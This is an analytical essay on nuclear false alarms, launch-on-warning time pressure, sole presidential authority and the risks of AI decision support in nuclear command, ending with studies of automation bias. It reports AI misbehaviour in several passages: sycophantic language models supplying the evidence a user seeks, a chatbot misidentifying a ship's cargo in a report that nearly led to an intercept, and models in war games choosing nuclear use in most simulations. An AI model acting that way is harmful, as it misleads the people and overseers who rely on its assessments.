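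Petrov could not have launched anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no leader could have decided on nuclear use from a single source of data, without confirmation from radars and other systems. If the Soviet Union followed that practice in 1983, the radars would have exposed the error within perhaps 15 minutes, even if Petrov had called the attack real. But the Russian government had its reputation to protect, and we can't know from a written procedure what frightened leaders would have done while they waited. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack under Operation RYaN. Petrov spared those leaders a very dangerous wait, though nobody knows whether it would have ended in war.

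### January 1995: a rocket that was there

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier rockets from that site, and its early flight looked to a Russian radar crew like that of an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the crew.

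Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many missiles would not have ruled out an attack when Russian radar detected a single Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Soviet and Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with one missile, whose warhead would explode high above the country and blind the radars before the main attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Accounts of the timing vary, but in most of them the crew determined within about ten minutes of launch that the rocket would land well outside Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic.

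The public evidence shows that the alarm reached Yeltsin, as it was supposed to when the system detected an unidentified missile, but not that he seriously considered retaliating. It doesn't support the claim, made by many writers, that this was the closest any leader has come to ordering a nuclear launch because of a false alarm. Relations with the United States were good. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had something to gain from appearing in firm control of the nuclear forces. The crew had correctly identified the object as a large rocket and lacked only a letter that another part of their government had received.

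### What a rule, a classifier and a trusting operator would have done

One way to test the claim about human judgement is to replace the people. The results below are estimates, since nobody can rerun the alarms:

| Alarm | Rule: react to any warning | Rule: wait for a second kind of sensor | Classifier that scores the warning | Operator who trusts the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Reports a mass attack | Rejects it at once | High score if it sees only the processed data, because the exercise imitated an attack; low if it reads the sensors | Reports a mass attack |
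| June 1980 | Alerts the bombers, as happened | Rejects it at once | Low score if it compares the command posts; uncertain if it sees one screen | Reports 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles |
| September 1983 | Reports five missiles | Waits for radar, then rejects it | Probably a high score, because the flash looked like an engine plume | Confirms the attack |
| January 1995 | Alerts the president, as happened | Little help, because Russian satellites covered the oceans poorly | Correctly identifies a large rocket, but not its purpose | Passes the warning on, as happened |

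In both American cases, the officers' main achievement was to compare the processed display with the sensor data. A program could do that too. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had a standing instruction to make the comparison.

The classifier's results depend mostly on the data it receives. Even a perfect record on past alarms would prove little, because none of the 3,850 American conferences involved an attack. A program that always output "no attack" would have been right in all of those cases, as well as in 1983 and 1995, but it would be useless as a warning system.

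People contributed most when they knew something that was not in the data. Petrov knew that the satellites were new and had an idea of what an American first strike would look like. A programmer could turn that idea into a rule to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. An officer's doubts also help only if the procedures allow the officer to act on them. A White House notification chart of about 1977, published by the National Security Archive, required a threat assessment conference to become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD's assessment was "medium or high". Software applying this rule in October 1979 would have had to distinguish "high confidence in the system" from an assessment of an attack.

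Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the command that judges whether an attack is happening should stay separate from the one that responds to it. In June 1980, this separation allowed NORAD to reject the warning while Strategic Air Command was still starting engines. If one AI system both assessed attacks and proposed responses, a single mistake could affect both.

### What the near misses can prove

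All the known alarms ended without nuclear use, but a nuclear war would have left few people to record a different outcome. If each of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 had carried a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophic mistake, all four would still have ended well about 66% of the time. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, the figure would be 99.6%. Four good outcomes are therefore almost no evidence of whether the officers were extremely reliable or fairly lucky.

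The record is also incomplete, partly on purpose. In June 1980 Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm that year until 2012. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, reported a seven-minute threat assessment conference caused by a computer mistake at a radar site, already the third such call that year. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* announced a collection of previously unpublished records on the alarms of 1977 to 1980 only in 2022. Serious alarms were thus more common than the famous cases suggest, though most were probably less dramatic. China, India and Pakistan have published nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell how often their warning systems have failed or what stopped the alarms from escalating.

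## Deciding within minutes: launch on warning and sole authority

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a land-based missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long. A president who wanted to fire back before the warheads landed would have less time than officers took to close the 1980 incident.

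### The time budget

Knight-Boyle estimates that the Pentagon's command centre could send a launch order about one minute after receiving it, and that crews could fire land-based missiles as little as two minutes later. If the incoming missiles took 30 minutes to arrive, the president would have to decide by about minute 27 to launch before impact.

Before then, sensors have to detect the launch, and officers have to assess the data and hold the emergency conference. Satellites detect the launch almost at once, or within minutes according to Cortino and Murphy, but radars pick up the missiles only about 10 minutes into their flight. Estimates of the time left for the decision vary widely. The Japan Times (2017) reports Blair's estimate of ten minutes at most, which is in line with the figure the Congressional Research Service cites. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch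 Under Attack Feasible?* Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six.

The sources broadly agree on flight times and launch times, so they must differ mainly on how long the steps in between would take. The table shows how long those steps would have to last to produce the high and low estimates, and applies the same durations to an attack from a submarine:

| | Land-based missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
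|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sending the order and firing land-based missiles | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Left for everything else | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Left for the president if detection, assessment and briefing take 17 minutes | 10 minutes | none |
| Left for the president if they take 24 minutes | 3 minutes | none |

In a submarine attack, staff would have to shorten or skip steps, perhaps by calling the president before radar had confirmed the launch. Several of the figures also come originally from Blair, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent.

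American submarines take longer to fire, 12 minutes according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and about 15 according to Knight-Boyle. The delay matters little, because a submarine hidden at sea can fire long after the enemy's warheads have landed.

### What counts as launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Officials often call it "launch under attack". *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, uses "employ before destruction" instead because the older terms have caused so much confusion.

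A leader who rides out an attack waits for the warheads to explode before responding. First use means ordering a nuclear strike before the other side has used nuclear weapons. In a false alarm, launch on warning becomes first use, because the strike that the leader believes is retaliation starts the war.

Insiders have argued about launch on warning for decades. The science adviser Richard Garwin thought that it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the Washington Post (National Security Archive, 2019). As a presidential candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" (National Security Archive, 2019), but the land-based missiles have stayed on alert.

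Officially, the United States keeps the option of launching on warning but does not rely on it. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that the Biden administration confirmed this in 2022. But in a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, former defence secretary William Perry and Tom Collina argue that high alert, combined with the prospect of losing missiles on the ground, could force a president "into a dangerous corner".

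### Why silos create the pressure

According to Chambers and colleagues, this pressure arises when a leader has warning that some weapons are under threat, cannot move them to safety, and can still fire them in time. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions. Bombers can take off and come back. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation.

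The pressure also depends on the size of the attack. If an attack threatened only a few silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other land-based missiles, as well as its submarines and bombers. The loss would matter much only if the attack were massive, and in 2019 Chambers and colleagues judged that only Russia had enough weapons to contemplate such an attack.

Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that launch on warning is relevant only to a large surprise attack, when few submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert. In a crisis, the United States would already have dispersed more of its forces and would depend less on the silos. If Weaver is right, launch on warning is most useful when nobody expects an attack, which is also when an alarm is most likely to be false.

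A second source of pressure is the fear that an attack will kill the president or cut communications with the forces, and submarines do not remove it. A president who doubts that a launch order could get through later has a reason to give it now. Predelegation and the Soviet Perimeter system were both attempts to deal with that fear.

### One person's decision

The president's sole authority rests on the constitutional role of commander-in-chief and on long-standing policy. The National Security Council first put it in writing in 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. Generals may advise, but neither they nor Congress can overrule an order. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

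Officers must refuse an illegal order, such as one for a strike that would violate the law of armed conflict. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Few people would know enough to raise such doubts. Command centre staff and the head of STRATCOM would know why the president wanted a strike, but missile crews would not, and they would have to presume that the order was lawful.

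In practice, anyone's ability to object would depend on how much time there was. Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly and asked for a strike, officers should ask what was happening and bring in advisers. With no missiles in flight, they could take as long as they needed. If there were a warning of attack, every question would use up some of the president's few minutes, and the warning would seem to justify the order.

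Officials have occasionally improvised further checks. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told commanders to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, Milley asked officers to call him about any such order. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would not have had to comply in either case.

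Defenders of sole authority argue that it keeps the decision with an elected civilian and guarantees that someone can respond. If the law required a second official's consent, an attacker could block retaliation by killing that official. The defence secretary, who is usually proposed for this role, is a presidential appointee and may not be much of a check. Critics answer that no single person is reliable enough. In one poll, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the arrangement. Weaver considers an unprovoked launch very unlikely but concedes that there is little protection against a president who acts erratically during a war.

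Most reform proposals concern first use. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defence secretary to certify that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require certification from both the defence secretary and the attorney general, except under enemy attack. Whether Congress may limit the president's power at all is unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. Dumbacher thinks limits on first strikes are more achievable than changes to retaliation, but doubts that the current bills will advance.

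These proposals would do little to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. Even critics of sole authority accept that a president could not consult Congress with missiles on the way. During a convincing false alarm, everyone involved would believe that the exception for enemy attack applied.

### Whether AI buys time

Supporters of AI in early warning often argue that it would give leaders longer to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* gives the usual argument, that software processing large volumes of satellite and radar data would provide more time for decisions. General Anthony Cotton, when he led STRATCOM, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, expects AI to detect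 signs of change long before analysts do. These uses are mostly still planned, and Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" to others at the Pentagon.

One objection is that software cannot lengthen a missile's flight time. Chambers and colleagues conclude that in a large attack "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". Minutes could still matter, because two more would nearly double Lewis's estimate of the time the president would have to decide, though they would add only a fifth to Blair's.

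However, much of the early delay comes from waiting for the missiles to rise into the radars' view, which software cannot speed up. The only way to save that time is to act on satellite data alone, which gives up the protection against false alarms that comes from requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. A classifier with an excellent test record would make this tempting. But having five minutes to decide instead of three would not make up for a wrong assessment, and Dumbacher considers inaccurate information the key risk that AI poses to nuclear systems.

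AI might help more by quickly ruling out false alarms before they reach the president. Chambers and colleagues suggest that the United States could prioritize reducing false alarms over getting slightly earlier warnings.

The largest gain would come from warning before a launch. If analysts know how another state's nuclear forces normally behave, they may notice launch preparations hours or days ahead. This is the kind of work Correll has in mind. Chambers and colleagues say American agencies did it intensively during the Cold War but have since neglected it. They think false positives would do limited harm, because such warnings would prompt planning rather than a strike. But if that planning led the United States to send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, Russia might mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

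Adversaries can also use the same speed, which is Shanahan's worry about software that tracks mobile launchers. In one scenario from Chambers and colleagues, American intelligence learns that North Korea is about to disperse its mobile launchers, and leaders believe they have little time left to destroy them. One side would then have gained time by leaving the other with less. Cortino and Murphy expect hypersonic missiles to add to the problem by cutting decision time greatly.

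A third objection, plausible but conjectural, is that institutions may not leave the saved time to the leader. If assessment took two minutes instead of five, planners could give the president the other three, but they could also use them to prepare more options, or start to expect an answer three minutes earlier. Faster assessment might even make launch on warning feasible where assessment is now too slow, as against missiles from nearby submarines, or for states that have never had the option. China already appears to be moving towards launch on warning. A command could guard against these effects with a fixed rule, for example that nobody presents strike options until a second kind of sensor has confirmed the attack, but it could adopt that rule without AI.

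### Gaining time without AI

Giving up launch on warning would extend the time to decide from minutes to hours or days, far more than any software could. Chambers and colleagues oppose giving it up, arguing that if Russia were sure the United States would not launch its silo missiles on warning, Russia could be more confident of destroying them along with the bomber and submarine bases, and of forcing the United States to back down. They add that officers identified every past false alarm before it led to a presidential decision, but that record is too short to prove much.

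Perry and Collina reply that retaliation does not have to be immediate to deter. Their argument is stronger as long as submarines remain hard to find, because even Chambers and colleagues accept that Russia would face significant retaliation after a successful strike on the silos. Launch on warning then adds a little to an already strong deterrent but creates a small chance of an irreversible mistake. If submarines became easy to track, the case for keeping launch on warning would be much stronger.

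Physically taking missiles off alert is a separate proposal. A commission that Perry co-chaired rejected it in 2009, but by 2021 he was recommending it. Weaver says that the current missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. He also fears that states would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and that the winner would be tempted to strike first. A president could avoid both problems by ruling out launch on warning while leaving the missiles on alert. But other states could not verify that policy, and a president could reverse it during a crisis.

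Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president orders retaliation during the attack but schedules it for a set time later. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it. Mobile land-based missiles would be harder to destroy, but the Obama administration considered them and chose to replace the existing missiles instead. Stronger communications would ease the fear that an order must go out immediately or not at all.

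Practice is the cheapest measure. Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people who would advise a president had barely encountered the procedures, so they would spend part of those few minutes learning how the conference works. The researchers recommend regular exercises for senior advisers and suggest that a former elected official could play the president when the real one is too busy.

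## Advising leaders in a crisis

The Soviet Union tried to get warning of an attack days or weeks before any launch. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and ordered a worldwide search for the signs. The programme, named RYaN after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, combined a computer model in Moscow with long lists of things for spies to watch. It is probably the closest precedent for using software to advise nuclear-armed leaders on an enemy's intentions.

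### RYaN and the reports it asked for

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 study that the US government released in 2015, describes the Soviet computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence work for the White House, wrote it from intelligence sources. The software has never become public, so the study's figures are second-hand. According to the study, the model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data and produced a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet experts considered 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the number had fallen to about 45.

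That number measured Soviet weakness, not American preparations for an attack. Soviet officials connected the two by assuming that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. All 40,000 inputs could have been correct without providing any evidence of what Ronald Reagan intended to do.

Spies were supposed to supply the more direct evidence. In February 1983 Moscow instructed its London station to watch for lit windows and extra cars at government buildings at night, unusual activity at blood donation centres, and signs that church leaders and bankers had received a warning. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published the instructions. A KGB catalogue of late 1984, preserved in East German archives, lists 292 such indicators. It remains unclear how far the spies' reports fed into the computer model.

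According to Gordievsky, the officers in London mostly did not believe that an attack was coming. They still reported alarming signs, because Moscow had ordered them to and expressing doubt was bad for their careers. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he thought the exercise a waste of time, but his service carried it out anyway.

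Orders to report anything alarming can make the reports much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose, to use invented figures, officers report lit windows 90% of the time when an attack is in preparation and 30% of the time when it is not. Each report then triples the odds of an attack. If such an order raises the second figure to 80%, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.125. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds by about 59,000 at the original rates, but by only about 3 under the order. An analyst or program that kept using the old weights would overstate the odds by a factor of about 18,000. More computing power would not correct this, because the error comes from how the reports were written.

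In November 1983 NATO rehearsed its procedures for ordering nuclear use in an exercise called Able Archer. Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent its stations an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and asked them to look for further evidence. The officers therefore knew what evidence Moscow wanted. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

Language models could create the same feedback loop within minutes. They tend to agree with the views a user expresses, a fault researchers call sycophancy. If an adviser keeps asking a model for evidence that an enemy is about to strike, it will probably produce some.

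### What the tools can do, and what anyone has installed

Software already advises American commanders. Some programs predict where missiles will land. Saltini and colleagues describe others that check the missiles' tracks against intelligence databases and let commanders run "what-if" simulations of a response. Most of this is arithmetic on sensor data. In 2025, STRATCOM's annual statement to Congress included a section on AI in NC3 for the first time. It listed decision support as one use of AI but did not identify a product.

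The newer ideas go beyond arithmetic:

| Task | In nuclear command | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Proposed | Fielded: American military analysts use chatbots |
| Estimating an opponent's intent | Proposed | Tested in a simulation of coastguard encounters |
| Listing response options | Fielded for prepared options; proposed for options that AI generates | Fielded in conventional targeting |
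| Predicting an adversary's reaction | Fielded as conventional simulation; proposed for language models | Tested in war games |
| Adapting target plans | Fielded with human planners; proposed for continuous updating by AI | Fielded in conventional targeting |

"Proposed" here means that nobody has publicly confirmed more, though Saltini and colleagues suspect that some of it is further along.

Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero* describes a Chinese program that judges whether an approaching vessel is passing through, fishing or deliberately harassing the coastguard. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an older system of fixed rules. This is a real improvement, but in a simulation a programmer gives each vessel its intention. In a nuclear crisis, the opposing leaders may not have decided what to do yet, and their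 decision may depend on how the other side reacts.

Adaptive targeting would make the biggest practical difference. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to continuously generate, evaluate and reorder options as intelligence arrives. A president might then see an option that fits the situation much better than anything in the black book, but the lawyers who now review options in advance would have had at most a few minutes to assess it. An error in the incoming intelligence would also change the options presented, perhaps without anyone noticing.

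### The case for using them

Software can read far more than a staff can. Fortune (2024) reported that, well before the chatbot boom, an American contractor used AI to search unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. The search found twice as many companies and 400% more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone. Some of the extra names may be wrong, and "suspicious" is a broad category. Still, the search gives analysts leads to check that they would otherwise have missed. In a crisis that lasts for days, a similar search might find an overlooked report that the other side's bombers are moving for a routine exercise.

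A tool might also catch errors. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), outdated data was the likely cause, and the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting and command software, is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. Busy people skip tedious work such as checking the age of thousands of records, which a program can do routinely.

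An AI model could list in seconds the options that a frightened staff would overlook, such as calling on the hotline or sending bombers into the air and waiting. But it would need instructions to include responses other than strikes, and most published proposals are about strikes.

The most specific argument comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, rejects any machine authority over nuclear use but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study escalation. Planners in a war with China would have to guess how far they could go before China used nuclear weapons. Peters imagines a model built on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed objectives, the forces on each side and what each has at stake. Asked about a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on Hainan island,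 it might give these chances:

- 68% that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
- 20% that it does nothing
- 10% that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2% that it strikes Hawaii with one

If the president had already ordered a nuclear strike in reply to a Chinese one, a commander could ask a model which version of the strike was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. The forecast would be one input among several. Peters argues that if models predict such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use them.

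That conditional forecast is hard to test. Checking whether such forecasts are well calibrated would take many comparable cases, but there have been very few large attacks on a nuclear-armed state's home territory, and none led to nuclear use. Testing a language model on past crises doesn't solve the problem, because its training data include the outcomes of crises such as the Cuban missile crisis. A model could forecast elections and ordinary wars very well and still be badly wrong here, and a planner would have no way to know.

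Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI models playing nuclear powers used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. The result does not refute the proposal, because playing a leader is a different task from forecasting one. But it suggests that a model may greatly overstate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons compared with how real leaders have behaved, and a planner would want to rule that out before trusting the 10% figure.

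The deeper problem, which RYaN also had, is that the forecast partly reflects what planners already assume. Peters's model takes "assumed" Chinese objectives as an input, so if planners assume that China would risk nuclear war over Hainan, that assumption will partly determine the percentage they get. A more modest peacetime use, which wouldn't require anyone to believe the 68% figure, would be to find gaps in planners' knowledge. They could run the model under several rival assumptions about what China wants, see which ones change the forecast most, and send intelligence officers to investigate those.

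### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had produced the report's central claim. CNN disclosed the episode on 18 September, citing four people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

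In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) recounts that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air.

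Officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after looking more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. CNN did not name the officials, and Keating notes that it is also unclear how they found the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

There is reason to doubt one anonymous source's claim that the report "almost started a war". In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and China protested furiously but did nothing more. A forced boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but most of the steps towards a fight between China and the United States would still have remained. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the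 report entered the nuclear command system.

The Yinhe incident also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

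The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Readers may treat an answer with some suspicion when they see it in a chatbot window, but in the standard format this one looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Officials learned that AI had generated the report only when they investigated it, with aircraft already airborne. They might have checked sooner under the rule Shanahan proposed in September 2025, which would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule will become less useful as AI use spreads, because once every report carries the label, officials can't use it to decide which ones to check. Linking each claim to the original intercept or document would stay useful for longer, and would have let a reader ask which line of the manifest mentioned nuclear components.

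### Epistemic capture

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, so checking it for invented facts is not enough. Suppose three agencies think an adversary is dispersing its missiles for an exercise and two think it is preparing to fire. "Analysts assess that the movement is probably an exercise" is accurate, but it leaves out the two dissenting agencies, which a president would want to know about. People write such summaries too. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the public version of the main estimate on Iraq's weapons had dropped many of the qualifications in the classified one. A language model that condenses hundreds of reports would make thousands of choices about what to leave out, and nobody would review most of them.

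In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He argued that the worst nuclear risks from AI may come from software that shapes what commanders believe, rather than from software with authority over the weapons.

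The difference is whether checking would help. The officials who opened the file on the Chinese ship found original intelligence that did not support the report. If an AI system had chosen, translated and ranked the intercepts they saw and answered their follow-up questions, they could have checked carefully and found that everything agreed with the report.

In an emergency conference, a president who hears the same assessment from the defence secretary, the intelligence chief and the head of STRATCOM would reasonably take it as strong evidence. If all three staffs had used the same model to prepare, however, the three assessments would be closer to one opinion, because an error in the model could affect all of them.

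Shanahan's warning is a forecast, and no public case shows a nuclear command in the condition he describes. RYaN came fairly close with 1980s technology, because Moscow had decided what its officers should look for and then treated their reports as independent evidence. The obvious protection is to keep some analysts who work from the original material without the shared tool, and to show the president where their conclusions differ from the tool's. This costs money, and if the tools keep improving, the separate analysts will usually be wrong when they disagree with the tools, so budget officials will find them hard to defend. The analysts would have to be in place before a crisis, because Shanahan also expects that there may be no time during one to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

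## Checking the machine under time pressure

Analysts who work apart from the shared software protect a leader only if someone is willing to doubt the machine when it matters. Psychologists have studied that willingness since the 1990s, mostly with students and pilots. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert or recommendation despite available evidence against it. A warning officer risks this mistake by reporting an attack because the screen shows one, without looking at the sensor data. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a launch in the satellite picture because no alarm sounded.

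Following a machine is often sensible. If a program is right 99 times in 100 and an officer working alone is right 90 times in 100, the officer should usually follow the program, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. Following it becomes bias when the officer skips a check that was available and worth the time.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's output when the evidence favours it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. Stress may be as good an explanation for that mistake as distrust. A single case rarely settles the matter, because people judge it by how it ended. If the missiles reported by the computer in 1983 had been real, Petrov's doubts about it would be a notorious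 case of algorithm aversion. Experiments can instead present many cases in which the right answer is known.

### The simulated cockpit

The best-known early experiments are by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

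The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed the aid 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid improved routine performance but left people worse at handling its failures. That trade-off would be good in many jobs, but it could be terrible in nuclear warning, where a single failure could do more harm than all the routine successes do good.

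The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Underestimating a machine is evidently not enough to make people check it.

Skitka also tested whether people discount contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the other instruments. These students had no time limit and no other tasks, though, so the result shows how people weigh evidence when it is already in front of them.

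### Why people stop looking

Checking takes attention, and the joystick task needed attention constantly. A time limit makes checking even harder, and a machine's good record makes it seem pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a warning system can therefore weaken the human check on it, because operators get less practice at catching its mistakes.

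People also hand over responsibility to the aid, and students who agreed that they did so made more errors of both kinds. Telling people that they are responsible may not help. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots used to computerised cockpits, holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who themselves felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so an officer who sincerely reports having checked may not have done so.

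In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on air defence. He writes that operators who only monitor a machine are slower to notice trouble and take over, and gradually lose the ability to do the job by hand. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which people most need the skill are the hardest to simulate.

### Identifying aircraft, from nine countries to West Point

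*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, that was attributed to an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

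People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that novices are averse to AI advice, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experienced people strike a better balance. Switching rates alone can't prove that, because people should switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is good. But among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background also used AI advice more accurately, which supports the interpretation for that group. Respondents switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

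In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide:

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
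| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also adjusted their reliance to evidence of reliability, as justified trust requires. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The young civilians switched about as often in both cases.

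The cadets were clearly less prone to errors of commission, but the study can't show that military training was the reason. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The estimate adjusts for practice scores and AI background, but the groups may differ in other ways.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is doubtful because the number of rounds they counted, 1,592 for the civilians, is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the respondent's first answer. Someone who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting good advice. This problem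 does not explain the cadets' lower rate of bias. They were more accurate to begin with, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often, yet they gave in less.

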